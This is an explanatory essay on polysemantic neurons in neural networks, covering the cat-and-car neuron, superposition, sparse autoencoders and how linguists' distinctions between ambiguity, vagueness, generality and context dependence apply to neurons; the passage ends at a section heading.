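# Polysemantic neurons and features: ambiguity, vagueness and what would resolve them

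## What is a polysemantic neuron?

A polysemantic neuron is a neuron in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The name comes from linguistics, where a polysemous word has several related meanings. For example, "newspaper" can mean a sheet of paper or the company that prints it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, use the term more loosely, mostly for neurons whose apparent meanings are unrelated.

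### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron is a small computation that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

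Some neurons are easy to describe. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. These neurons fire on curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one. A neuron like this, with a single meaning, is called monosemantic.

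A layer of 512 neurons yields 512 activations for each input, which form a vector, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an early article on InceptionV1, calls this space activation space and treats each neuron as one of its axes. A direction in the space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron corresponds to the direction made only of that neuron. How far an activation vector extends along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight in the mixture. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

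The axes, each of which corresponds to a single neuron, may not be the directions worth studying. A function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this encourages the network's features to line up with its neurons to some extent during training. A feature is a variable that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. (*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post, points out that the same authors use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers.) The tendency to line up with neurons seems real but weak, since random directions in *Feature Visualization* often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did.

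### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e, or 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* introduced it as one of the neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". The researchers started from an image of random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This procedure tends to give one picture, so they made several at once and added a term that penalised similarity between them. For most neurons, the pictures still had an evident theme, such as various kinds of ball for one neuron. For 4e:55, they showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later wrote that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

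A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated objects because they share a single property. For example, a neuron in an earlier layer of the same network at first looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied set of pictures, some of them without eyes, suggested that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, since those that activated the neuron included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

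Olah and colleagues considered whether 4e:55 is a case of the same kind, responding to some shape or sheen common to cats and cars, and concluded that it is not. Everything in an optimised picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the neuron responded to a shared property, we would expect the pictures to show that property and leave out whatever is peculiar to cats or to cars. Instead, they show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

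This is decent evidence against any simple visual property, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. *Zoom In* makes the argument in two sentences, while it gives seven separate lines of evidence for the curve detectors. The argument relies on people failing to see a common element in the pictures, and *Feature Visualization* warns that the term that forces the pictures apart can put unrelated things into them. The argument also depends on what counts as unrelated. InceptionV1 has neurons that fire on dog heads facing either left or right, which the network detects along two separate pathways and then joins. Olah and colleagues do not call these neurons polysemantic, because both cases belong to one variable, the presence of a dog's head. That seems right, but a person has to judge that two views of a dog belong together and that a cat and a car do not.

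Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread the canonical examples, of which the essay calls the cat-and-car neuron the most famous. According to the essay, what looked like an arbitrary mixture was mostly the result of a network extending a neuron's role from one case to the next.

### Twenty-five links behind one weight

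Polysemantic neurons became a research problem because Olah and colleagues hoped to explain networks through circuits, which are small sets of features together with the weights that connect them. When both ends of a connection have clear meanings, the weight between them has one too. For example, InceptionV1 contains a car detector that draws on window detectors and wheel detectors. The weights from the window detectors are positive at the top of the area it examines, and the weights from the wheel detectors are positive at the bottom. Anyone can read these weights as a rule that windows above wheels are evidence of a car.

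Suppose two connected neurons each have five meanings. Any meaning of the first might be relevant to any meaning of the second, so there are 25 possible links, but the network has only one weight for all of them. That weight might be positive because cat faces are evidence for cats. If the first neuron also responds to cars, the same weight will raise the second neuron's activation whenever a car appears, and an observer who sees only the weight cannot tell the useful link from the side effect. Three such neurons in a row allow 125 readings. Activations are as hard to interpret as weights, since a high activation of 4e:55 could mean that the picture contains a cat or a car.

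Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "resolve" polysemantic neurons, either by unfolding a trained network into a larger one with purer neurons or by training networks that never form polysemantic ones. Resolving a neuron in this sense means describing it so that no uncertainty remains about what its activation stands for.

### Superposition is an explanation, polysemanticity an observation

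The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, each along its own direction. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must lie at other angles, and one active feature then looks like faint activity in several others. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe what they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron devoted to cars and the next layer spreads the same information over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues later produced superposition on purpose in tiny networks with artificial data by making the features sparse, so that each was absent from most inputs.

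People in the field often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, which causes confusion. Researchers observe polysemanticity by checking what makes a neuron fire, while superposition is a claim about how the network stores information. If a layer uses superposition, it will have polysemantic neurons, because there are not enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, in at least three ways.

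The first is a layer with no more features than neurons, all at right angles, whose directions simply do not coincide with the neurons. Take a network that has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural method uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2,$$

with some neurons responding to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$. Someone who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and may well call it polysemantic. There are two variables and two dimensions, and a rotation of the axes clears up the confusion entirely.

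Alternatively, the network might encode a feature in a curved or otherwise non-linear way rather than as a direction, so that the neurons involved make no sense individually. A third possibility is that the layer has nothing worth calling a feature. For example, a network might memorise eight items, number them from 0 to 7, and write each number in binary across three neurons. The neuron for the last digit would fire on items 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have nothing in common except the odd numbers that the network arbitrarily gave them. The known constructions that take this to extremes need more precise weights than training is likely to produce, so this possibility is worth knowing about but is unlikely to explain most polysemantic neurons in trained networks.

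Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, say there is "ample evidence" that networks store features in superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues first described it.

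### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the cause, researchers can try to find the directions along which the network stores its features and read those instead of the neurons. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Each element, or latent, has a direction that is fixed after training and an activation of its own that changes with the input.

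In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activation vector $a$ and computes a number $z_i$, the activation of latent $i$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + c_i)$$

Each latent thus works like a neuron of its own, with its own weights $e_i$ and constant $c_i$, and the ReLU sets it to exactly zero on inputs that do not suit it. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the $n$ latents by adding up their directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation, along with a constant vector $m$. The result is the reconstruction $r$:

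$$r = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n + m$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many activations:

$$\text{loss} = \|a - r\|^2 + \lambda \left( z_1 \|d_1\| + z_2 \|d_2\| + \dots + z_n \|d_n\| \right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which keeps the SAE from switching every latent off. The second term penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activation, which discourages the SAE from using thousands of latents for every input. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty includes the length of each latent's direction, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise the SAE could reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

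Bricken and colleagues built their SAEs to get "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than the neuron. For a layer of 512 neurons, they focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). In the older example, neuron 4e:55 fires on both cat faces and car fronts. The hope is that a picture of a cat would activate a latent for cat faces and leave the one for car fronts at zero.

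The two terms of the loss reward the SAE for reconstructing activations accurately and for using few latents. Neither measures whether each latent has a single meaning, so researchers have to check that afterwards. Both papers call the latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that the network itself may not represent what a latent picks out.

### Is "many meanings" the right description?

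A neuron like 4e:55 is called polysemantic because it fires on things that people see as unrelated. The word suggests that the neuron has several separate meanings, as "bank" does. If it does, the usual remedy of splitting them makes sense, but the same observation also fits other descriptions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) discuss a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Whether it has two meanings or one therefore depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once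 about 1% of the time or less.

Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. There are four possible features, and exactly one is present at a time. The network predicts better when the neuron fires for two of the features, A and B, than when it fires for A alone. They describe such a neuron as representing its features "ambiguously". But nothing downstream of the neuron distinguishes A from B, so one could just as well say that it has one broad meaning, "A or B", just as "aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without being ambiguous between them.

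The choice of description has practical consequences. If a neuron is ambiguous, a dictionary that separates its meanings has recovered something about the network. If it has one broad meaning, splitting it introduces distinctions that the network does not make, and it should be given a better general description instead. A neuron could also be vague, as "tall" is, with a response that fades out over borderline cases. Splitting it would only create more borderline cases. Or it could resemble "I", which follows one rule but refers to a different person with each speaker, and its label would then have to include the context. Do 4e:55 and neurons like it have many meanings, or does one of these other descriptions fit better?

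## How does ambiguity differ from vagueness, generality and context dependence?

Linguists and philosophers face the same choice with words. When people apply one word to two different things, the word may have two meanings or a single meaning that covers both, and its use alone often does not show which. They usually distinguish ambiguity, vagueness, generality and context dependence.

"Bat" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, the flying animal and the baseball bat. "Aunt" is general because it leaves open which parent's sister she is. "I" depends on context because it follows one rule, which is to refer to whoever is speaking. All three examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases. The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man of 1.8 metres, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly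 not tall, a case that no measurement or study of the word could settle.

An ambiguous word is homonymous if its meanings are unrelated, as with "bat", and polysemous if they are related, as with "newspaper". *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) describes three criteria for whether meanings are related: speakers' intuitions, the history of the word, and whether the mind stores the meanings under one entry or several. These criteria can give different answers. The river bank and the savings bank are a standard example of unrelated meanings, yet they share an origin, as *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* (Liebesman and Magidor, 2022) notes. Most neurons that researchers call polysemantic respond to unrelated things, so in a linguist's terms they would be homonymous, if they are ambiguous at all.

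Many cognitive linguists use "vagueness" to mean generality. *Sense individuation*, by Geeraerts, calls "neighbour" vague because it does not specify a man or a woman. Nobody would ask a speaker which of the two senses of "neighbour" was intended, so in the four-way scheme the word is general. When these linguists debate whether a word is polysemous or vague, they are asking whether it is ambiguous or general, not whether it has borderline cases.

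A word can have more than one of these properties, so it is better to ask which ones it has than to assign it to a single category. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person. The second meaning is vague, because childhood has no exact last day, and general, because it covers both boys and girls. "Tall" is vague and also depends on context, since a man can be tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player.

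### The contradiction test

A test for ambiguity that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine is whether a word can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing at once. Geeraerts gives the example "Sandeman is a port, but not a port", which is true because Sandeman is a fortified wine and not a harbour. By contrast, "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, even if everybody knows that she is the mother's sister and not the father's. If "aunt" had a separate meaning for each side of the family, a speaker could affirm one and deny the other.

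The test can also detect ambiguity when one meaning of a word includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or, among breeders, a male one. Zwicky and Sadock observe in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) that one can say of a female "That's a dog, but it isn't a dog" without contradiction. Saying "That's a lion, but it isn't a lion" of a lioness is contradictory. Such cases are harder to judge because the two meanings overlap so much that many people need a moment to notice the difference.

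A word can pass the test without being ambiguous, though. "That man is tall but he's not tall" can make sense with enough stress on the second "tall", if the speaker has switched from one standard of comparison to another. So passing the test shows that the word contributed something different each time it was used, but not whether it has two meanings or one meaning that the context completes in two ways.

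### Conjunction reduction and zeugma

The test for ambiguity that philosophers rely on most is to merge two sentences so that the suspect word occurs only once. "The colours are light" and "The feathers are light" are both fine, but "The colours and the feathers are light" is odd, because "light" has to mean "not dark" and "not heavy" at once. Linguists call this effect zeugma and treat it as evidence of ambiguity. "Toronto and numbers exist" is not odd in this way, although some philosophers have thought that "exist" is ambiguous between physical things and abstract ones.

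Zwicky and Sadock make the test more exact by counting readings. "Tossed down" can mean "ate quickly" or "threw to the ground". If the verb were merely general, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" would allow four possibilities: both men ate, both threw, or one did each, in either order. The sentence has only two readings, in which both men did the same thing, so the verb is ambiguous. The mixed readings work only as a joke. By contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" leaves open whether she achieved each position recently or long ago, and all four combinations are possible. That sentence is therefore general about timing rather than ambiguous.

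The test can't detect ambiguity in words like "dog", where one meaning would include the other. Consider "I saw a dog, and so did Harold", and suppose that "dog" has both the broad and the male-only meaning. On a crossed reading, the speaker saw a male and Harold saw a canine of either sex. Any situation that fits this reading also fits the one on which both people saw a canine of either sex. The hearer can always use the broad meaning, so the sentence never sounds odd, and the test indicates generality whether or not the word is ambiguous.

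The test also fails to separate context dependence from ambiguity. If Ann and Bob each say "I am hungry", we can't merge their remarks into one sentence that keeps a single "I" for both speakers. Liebesman and Magidor therefore describe these as tests for any kind of variation in what a word contributes, with ambiguity as only one possible source. Liu distinguishes ambiguity from context dependence by how the range of things a word can stand for is fixed. Speakers learn a conventional set of senses for a polysemous word, whereas for "I" they learn a rule that they can apply at once to someone they have never met.

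All these tests rely on the judgment of competent speakers. No one has that kind of competence with a neuron's activations, so researchers have to find substitutes, such as checking whether the inputs that activate the neuron fall into separate groups.

### Borderline cases and the sorites

A vague word, by contrast, has absolute borderline cases, which no method could settle. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness calls a case relative if it is borderline only for a particular method of checking. For example, an onlooker may be unable to tell whether a boy is obese, but his mother can work out his body mass index, and that may settle the question.

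The standard way to bring out vagueness is a sorites series, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, sets the paradox out in three statements:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. If a collection of grains is a heap, adding or removing one grain does not change that.
3. One grain does not make a heap.

Each statement looks true, but if we apply the second 9,999 times, removing a grain each time, we conclude that one grain is a heap, which contradicts the third. Denying the second statement seems no better, because in ordinary logic this means that some exact number of grains makes a heap while one fewer does not. Epistemicists, notably the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accept that consequence. They think "heap" has a sharp boundary, and that vagueness is our inability to know where it lies.

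Others replace truth and falsity with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each small step in the argument is then almost wholly true, but the errors add up over the series. This is an appealing explanation of why the argument persuades people, but the approach has two problems. If "Donald is bald" is true to degree 0.5, the usual rules also give degree 0.5 to "Donald is bald and he is not bald", which sounds simply false. Exact degrees also put a sharp line at every point on the scale, when even one sharp line seemed too many.

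A word with borderline cases is vague, but it may also be ambiguous. If we turned a baseball bat into the animal particle by particle, there would be doubtful cases in between, and "bat" would still have two meanings. A smooth curve of judgements also doesn't prove that any individual's concept is smooth. Égré illustrates "tall" with a threshold that is normally distributed around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the chance that a man's height exceeds it is 50% at 180 cm, about 84% at 185 cm and about 98% at 190 cm. Speakers who each draw a sharp line at a different height would produce the same S-shaped curve as speakers who are all unsure, so telling them apart requires looking at individuals. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg did this with questions such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, and found that people disagreed with each other and were also inconsistent in their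 own answers.

### What if the tests disagree?

*Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries* (Geeraerts, 1993) is the best-known criticism of the tests meant to distinguish ambiguity from generality, which Geeraerts calls "vagueness".

The tests can give different answers for the same word. Besides contradiction and conjunction, Geeraerts considers a test from Aristotle, which is to look for a single definition that covers every use of the word and still sets it apart from other words. "Brother of someone who has a child" does this for "uncle". No definition does this for the two kinds of port, since one broad enough for both, such as "thing", would fit almost any noun. "Dog" has one meaning by Aristotle's test, because "canine" covers the males as well, but two by the contradiction test.

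The result of a single test can also depend on the surrounding words. "Judy's dissertation is thought-provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, apparently because "dissertation" has to mean first a text and then a stack of paper. Yet "Judy's dissertation is still thought-provoking though yellowed with age" makes the same switch and sounds natural. Geeraerts gives another example, from the linguist Alan Cruse. "John likes X and Y" sounds fine when X and Y are neighbours in this list: blondes, racehorses, fast cars, elegant clothes, expensive aftershave, vintage port, marshmallows. But "John likes blondes and marshmallows" is awkward. Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to count the senses of "like", which has only "a seamless fabric of meaning-potential".

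Cruse's chain is a sorites series in which every link seems to preserve the meaning of "like", but the two ends differ. If that is right, "has the same meaning as" is itself vague, and some words will be borderline cases of ambiguity. David Tuggy reached a related view in an article printed alongside Geeraerts's. Kudrnacova, in *Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in Polysemy*, summarises his view as placing polysemy halfway between ambiguity and generality, with "bat" near the ambiguity end and "aunt" near the generality end.

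Dunbar (2001) defended the distinction in *Towards a cognitive analysis of polysemy, ambiguity, and vagueness*. He gave up the definitional test as unreliable and applied the other two only to what a word means, not to what a speaker uses it to refer to on some occasion. His main point was that the tests ask people to reflect on their own language, and that the mind could still make the distinction even if the tests for it are weak. This seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Tuggy proposed. A distinction can have borderline cases and still be worth drawing, as with tall and short people. The critics do show that one test on one sentence proves very little, and that some words may have no exact number of meanings.

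Comparing languages does not help much either. The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested that if a word is ambiguous, other languages should have separate words for its meanings. They do for "bat", but Croatian also has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and Mandarin has separate words for maternal and paternal grandmothers. The English words "uncle" and "grandmother" are still general, not ambiguous. Another language can have separate words for a distinction that the English word doesn't make, so its vocabulary isn't evidence that the English word is ambiguous.

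### The book on the shelf is a bestseller

Polysemy causes the most trouble for the conjunction test. The word "book" seems to mean a physical copy in some sentences and a text in others. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" seems to combine the two, since a copy sits on a shelf and a text sells millions. The sentence sounds ordinary, though by the test it should sound as odd as the example of the light colours and feathers. Linguists call such sentences copredications because they apply two descriptions to one noun, and the descriptions seem to need different kinds of thing.

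Viebahn, in *Ambiguity and Zeugma* (2018), concludes that ambiguous words do not reliably produce zeugma, so its absence is no meaningful evidence against ambiguity. This matters in philosophy because contested words such as "cause" and "know" would have related meanings if they had several, and the test would then fail on the words philosophers want to use it on. Moldovan, in *Descriptions and Tests for Polysemy* (2019), argues that the tests still work for homonymy and irregular polysemy, and need extra care only where the senses follow a regular pattern, as when an animal's name is also used for its meat.

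Liebesman and Magidor reply that the sentence about the bestseller counts against the test only if "book" has two meanings within it, and they doubt that it does. In their view, "on the shelf" can be true of a copy and, in a different way, of a text, through its copies. "Book" can then mean the text throughout, and the sentence is no more puzzling than "The book is sad and fascinating". Matthew Gotham instead proposes that "book" refers to a whole made up of a copy and its text, so the noun again has only one meaning in the sentence. Collins (2023), by contrast, argues that copredications are incoherent and only seem to make sense.

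None of these accounts is generally accepted, and all of them have to explain subtle contrasts. Liu notes that "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" is acceptable, while "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" is not. Both sentences seem to combine the same two senses of "school", the building and the people in it.

Even if Liebesman and Magidor are right, a natural-sounding conjunction shows only that the word has one meaning in that sentence, and it may have others elsewhere. They think "book" does vary in meaning. If a shelf holds three copies of *War and Peace*, "Exactly one book is on the shelf" is true on one reading and false on another. If the shelf holds one red copy, "The book on the shelf is red and was printed in millions of copies" sounds odd, although each half can be true separately. So they and Viebahn agree that passing the test does not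 rule out ambiguity, which is the most important point for anyone using the test.

Oddness remains some evidence for ambiguity, but it can have other causes. "*War and Peace* is well-written, as is my last e-mail" sounds odd just because it is peculiar to mention the two things together, and nobody would conclude from it that "well-written" has two meanings.

### Monosemy: the variation lies in the context

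If the same word combines easily with very different words, perhaps linguists credit words with too many meanings. Charles Ruhl argued in *On Monosemy* (1989) that a word typically has a single, rather abstract meaning, and that the variety dictionaries record comes from the contexts in which people use it. On his view, a dictionary that lists a dozen senses treats differences in context as differences in the word's meaning.

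Geeraerts illustrates this family of views with "chocolate", which can mean the solid food or the hot drink. Since "a cup of" calls for a liquid, a hearer who understands that phrase and knows the solid food can work out the drink, so there may be no need to store it as a second meaning. Liu cites a similar claim by Lloyd Humberstone that the verb "have" has a nonspecific meaning. We can naturally say in one sentence that a man has a house in the country, an interesting job and two children, although owning a house is very different from being a parent.

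A single general meaning can be too broad to be useful. For example, "in" could have one broad meaning, some kind of containment, that covers being in Florida, in therapy or in the Mafia. But "He is in therapy and the Mafia" sounds like a joke, which suggests that these kinds of containment are more separate than the broad meaning allows. Aristotle's test sensibly requires a general meaning to exclude something. "Thing" fails this test as a general meaning for both kinds of port because it excludes almost nothing.

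Geeraerts also objects that working out a meaning from context does not make it the same meaning. This seems to me the stronger of the two objections.

The drink and the solid food are different things to ask for, whether a hearer stores both meanings or derives one from the other. Monosemy is therefore a claim about where the variation comes from, and it doesn't settle how many distinct readings there are. It is still a useful corrective, and it may apply to the "John" neuron.

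### Is vagueness a kind of ambiguity?

Some theories of vagueness also blur the four-way scheme. Supervaluationism considers the different ways to make a vague word precise without misusing it, called its precisifications. For example, "tall" might mean "taller than 180 cm" or "taller than 181 cm". A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither if they differ. "Mr Stoop is tall" may then be neither true nor false, but "Either Mr Stoop is tall or he is not" is true whichever height counts as the cutoff.

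This also gives an answer to the sorites paradox. On every precisification, there is some day on which a person stops being a child, so it is true that there is such a day. But the day differs between precisifications, so it is not true of any particular day that childhood ends then. Critics find it suspicious to assert that there is such a day while declining to endorse any candidate.

Kit Fine and David Lewis, who developed this approach, described vagueness as hyper-ambiguity, in which a word has a great many precise meanings that are close together instead of two or three that are far apart. Braun and Sider go further in *Vague, So Untrue* (2007). They hold that a vague sentence expresses many propositions at once, and that one must eliminate the vagueness before calling the sentence true or false. Égré also classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, and says the difference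 is how close the meanings are. Two precise meanings of "tall", such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", are close, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, distinguishes the two with good reason. Speakers can use an ambiguous word with different meanings in one sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", where the first bank is a river's and the second is a business. Vague words resist such mixing, and the supervaluationist's treatment of "tall or not tall" works only if "tall" has the same cut-off both times. Michael Tye objected that an ambiguous sentence is not true just because it would be true under each of its disambiguations. Logicians normally want to know which meaning is intended before they assess a sentence.

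Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in how discovering them should affect a speaker's confidence. Someone who asserts that all bachelors are men need not retract the claim on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a young male seal, because they never intended that meaning. But someone who has called a ferry seaworthy should become less confident on learning that it is a borderline case.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness most clearly in what a speaker can intend. "Bat" definitely has two meanings, and a speaker can intend either. "Taller than 183 cm" is at most an acceptable way of sharpening "tall", and is not what a speaker ordinarily means by the word. Whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity depends partly on definition, and it is one if ambiguity covers any relation between one word and many precise interpretations. Even then, there is usually no fact about which precise interpretation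 of "tall" the speaker had in mind, as there is with "bat".

### What resolves each kind

Choosing a meaning resolves an ambiguity. If a speaker says "bat" and then adds "I meant the animal", they are still using the word literally, and no uncertainty remains about which meaning they intended.

Resolving generality takes more detail, such as "my mother's sister" in place of "my aunt". This detail is new information, which the speaker may not have. Zwicky and Sadock warn against the common mistake of calling a word ambiguous because an added word settles a question it left open. "She wore a white sweater" settles a question that "She wore a sweater" leaves open, but "sweater" is not ambiguous between white sweaters and coloured ones. An added word can resolve either ambiguity or generality, so the fact that it works does not show which was present. Likewise, sorting a neuron's inputs into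 two tidy classes does not show that the neuron is ambiguous rather than general.

The remedy for context dependence is to state the rule, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A hearer who knows this rule and knows who is speaking has nothing left to clear up. A list of everyone "I" has ever referred to would keep growing and would not explain the next use.

None of these removes vagueness. Some jockeys are borderline cases of "tall for a jockey" even when we know their heights to the millimetre. One option is to stipulate a boundary, as a law does when it counts everyone under eighteen as a child. Such a boundary can be simple, useful and close to existing practice, but it doesn't reveal what "child" already meant. Epistemicists believe that a true boundary exists, but even they have to stipulate one in practice, because nobody can find out where the true one lies. The other option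 is to report a degree instead of answering yes or no, such as a man's height or the share of speakers who would call him tall.

A word like "child" is both ambiguous and vague, and the ambiguity has to be resolved first. There is no point in asking at what age childhood ends until the hearer knows that the speaker meant a young person and not somebody's offspring.

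## What does it take for a neuron to have one meaning?

Speakers fix what a word means. If everyone stopped using "bat" for the animal, the word would lose that meaning. Tests for ambiguity work because these same speakers can tell when a sentence sounds odd. A neuron has no speakers to fix its meaning. Training set its weights, other neurons take its activation as input, and researchers labelled it afterwards. Before we can count a neuron's meanings, we need an account of what could give it a meaning at all.

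### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as a blue line on a map, and the content is what it represents, such as a river. In a neural network, the vehicle might be the activation of a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content might be a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

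*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of "feature" being used both for something in the network and for something in the world. Olah and colleagues meant something inside the network when they wrote "Features are connected by weights", but something in the pictures when they denied that neuron 4e:55 responds to a "subtle shared feature" of cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues describe a monosemantic neuron as "responding to a single feature", which puts features in the world, but elsewhere they call features directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues continue to use both senses, defining a feature technically as a geometric structure in activation space and conceptually as a "manipulable manifestation of a concept". They do at least attach a test to the definition, which is that increasing or suppressing the structure's activation should change the behaviour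 associated with the concept.

The double use of "feature" matters when people count features. "This latent is a single feature" is trivially true if a feature is a vehicle, because every latent has one direction, but it needs evidence if a feature is a content. Likewise, a dictionary of 4,096 latents has 4,096 vehicles, but those latents may have more or fewer contents between them.

The distinction also makes the term "polysemantic neuron" odd if superposition is the right explanation. The vehicles would then be directions, each of which may have one content, and a neuron would only be a part that several vehicles share. Similarly, the letters "c" and "a" are not ambiguous just because they occur in both "cat" and "car".

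### What could fix a neuron's content?

Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a vehicle represents: the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, the training examples, and its relations to other vehicles.

The simplest proposal, that a neuron represents whatever makes it fire, doesn't pick out a single meaning. A neuron that fires on cats also fires on whiskers and on cat-shaped things, and its activations may match all of these about equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore holds that statistical relations to many possible objects are not enough to give a state a definite content. It recommends looking at the "downstream consumers", the parts of the system that use the state to guide what happens next.

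Philosophers have made the same point about whether language models have beliefs. Researchers can often tell whether a statement is true by training a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Williams and colleagues report Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's objection that information in the activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it in a way that suits its content.

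If content depends on how the network uses its activity, we may be able to work out the content from that use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this idea with a network that judges whether two faces have the same expression. A researcher first writes a small causal model in which a variable for "same expression" stands between the inputs and the answer. If a pattern of activity in the network has the same causes and effects as that variable, the pattern inherits the variable's content. The patterns that qualify are generally not single neurons or sets of neurons.

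This proposal is the most promising because an experimenter can change the pattern and check whether the answer changes as the small model predicts. But it derives the pattern's meaning from the meanings of the inputs and the answer, which it takes for granted. It also needs a rule for networks that match the small model closely but not perfectly.

The choice between inputs and use also decides whether the "John" neuron in Llama has two contents or one.

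Relations between vehicles are the remaining option. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the contrast between a string of bits, which can encode anything given a suitable decoder, and a conscious experience of a red square, which could not equally be an experience of a green triangle. Its hypothesis is that a web of internal relations can fix content without an outside interpreter. It measures ambiguity as conditional entropy,

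$$\text{Ambiguity} = H(I \mid R),$$

the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains once the representation $R$ is known. If a neuron's firing leaves "cat" and "car" equally likely, its ambiguity is 1 bit. With four equally likely interpretations it is 2 bits, and if "cat" is 90% likely and "car" 10%, it is about 0.47 bits.

The formula is useful for measuring how much uncertainty there is, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. "Aunt" also leaves 1 bit open if the candidates are a mother's sister and a father's sister, both equally likely, even though the word is general rather than ambiguous. If the only candidate is "a parent's sister", the result is zero. Applying the formula requires a list of interpretations, and the dispute is over what belongs on that list.

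### Five criteria for a single meaning

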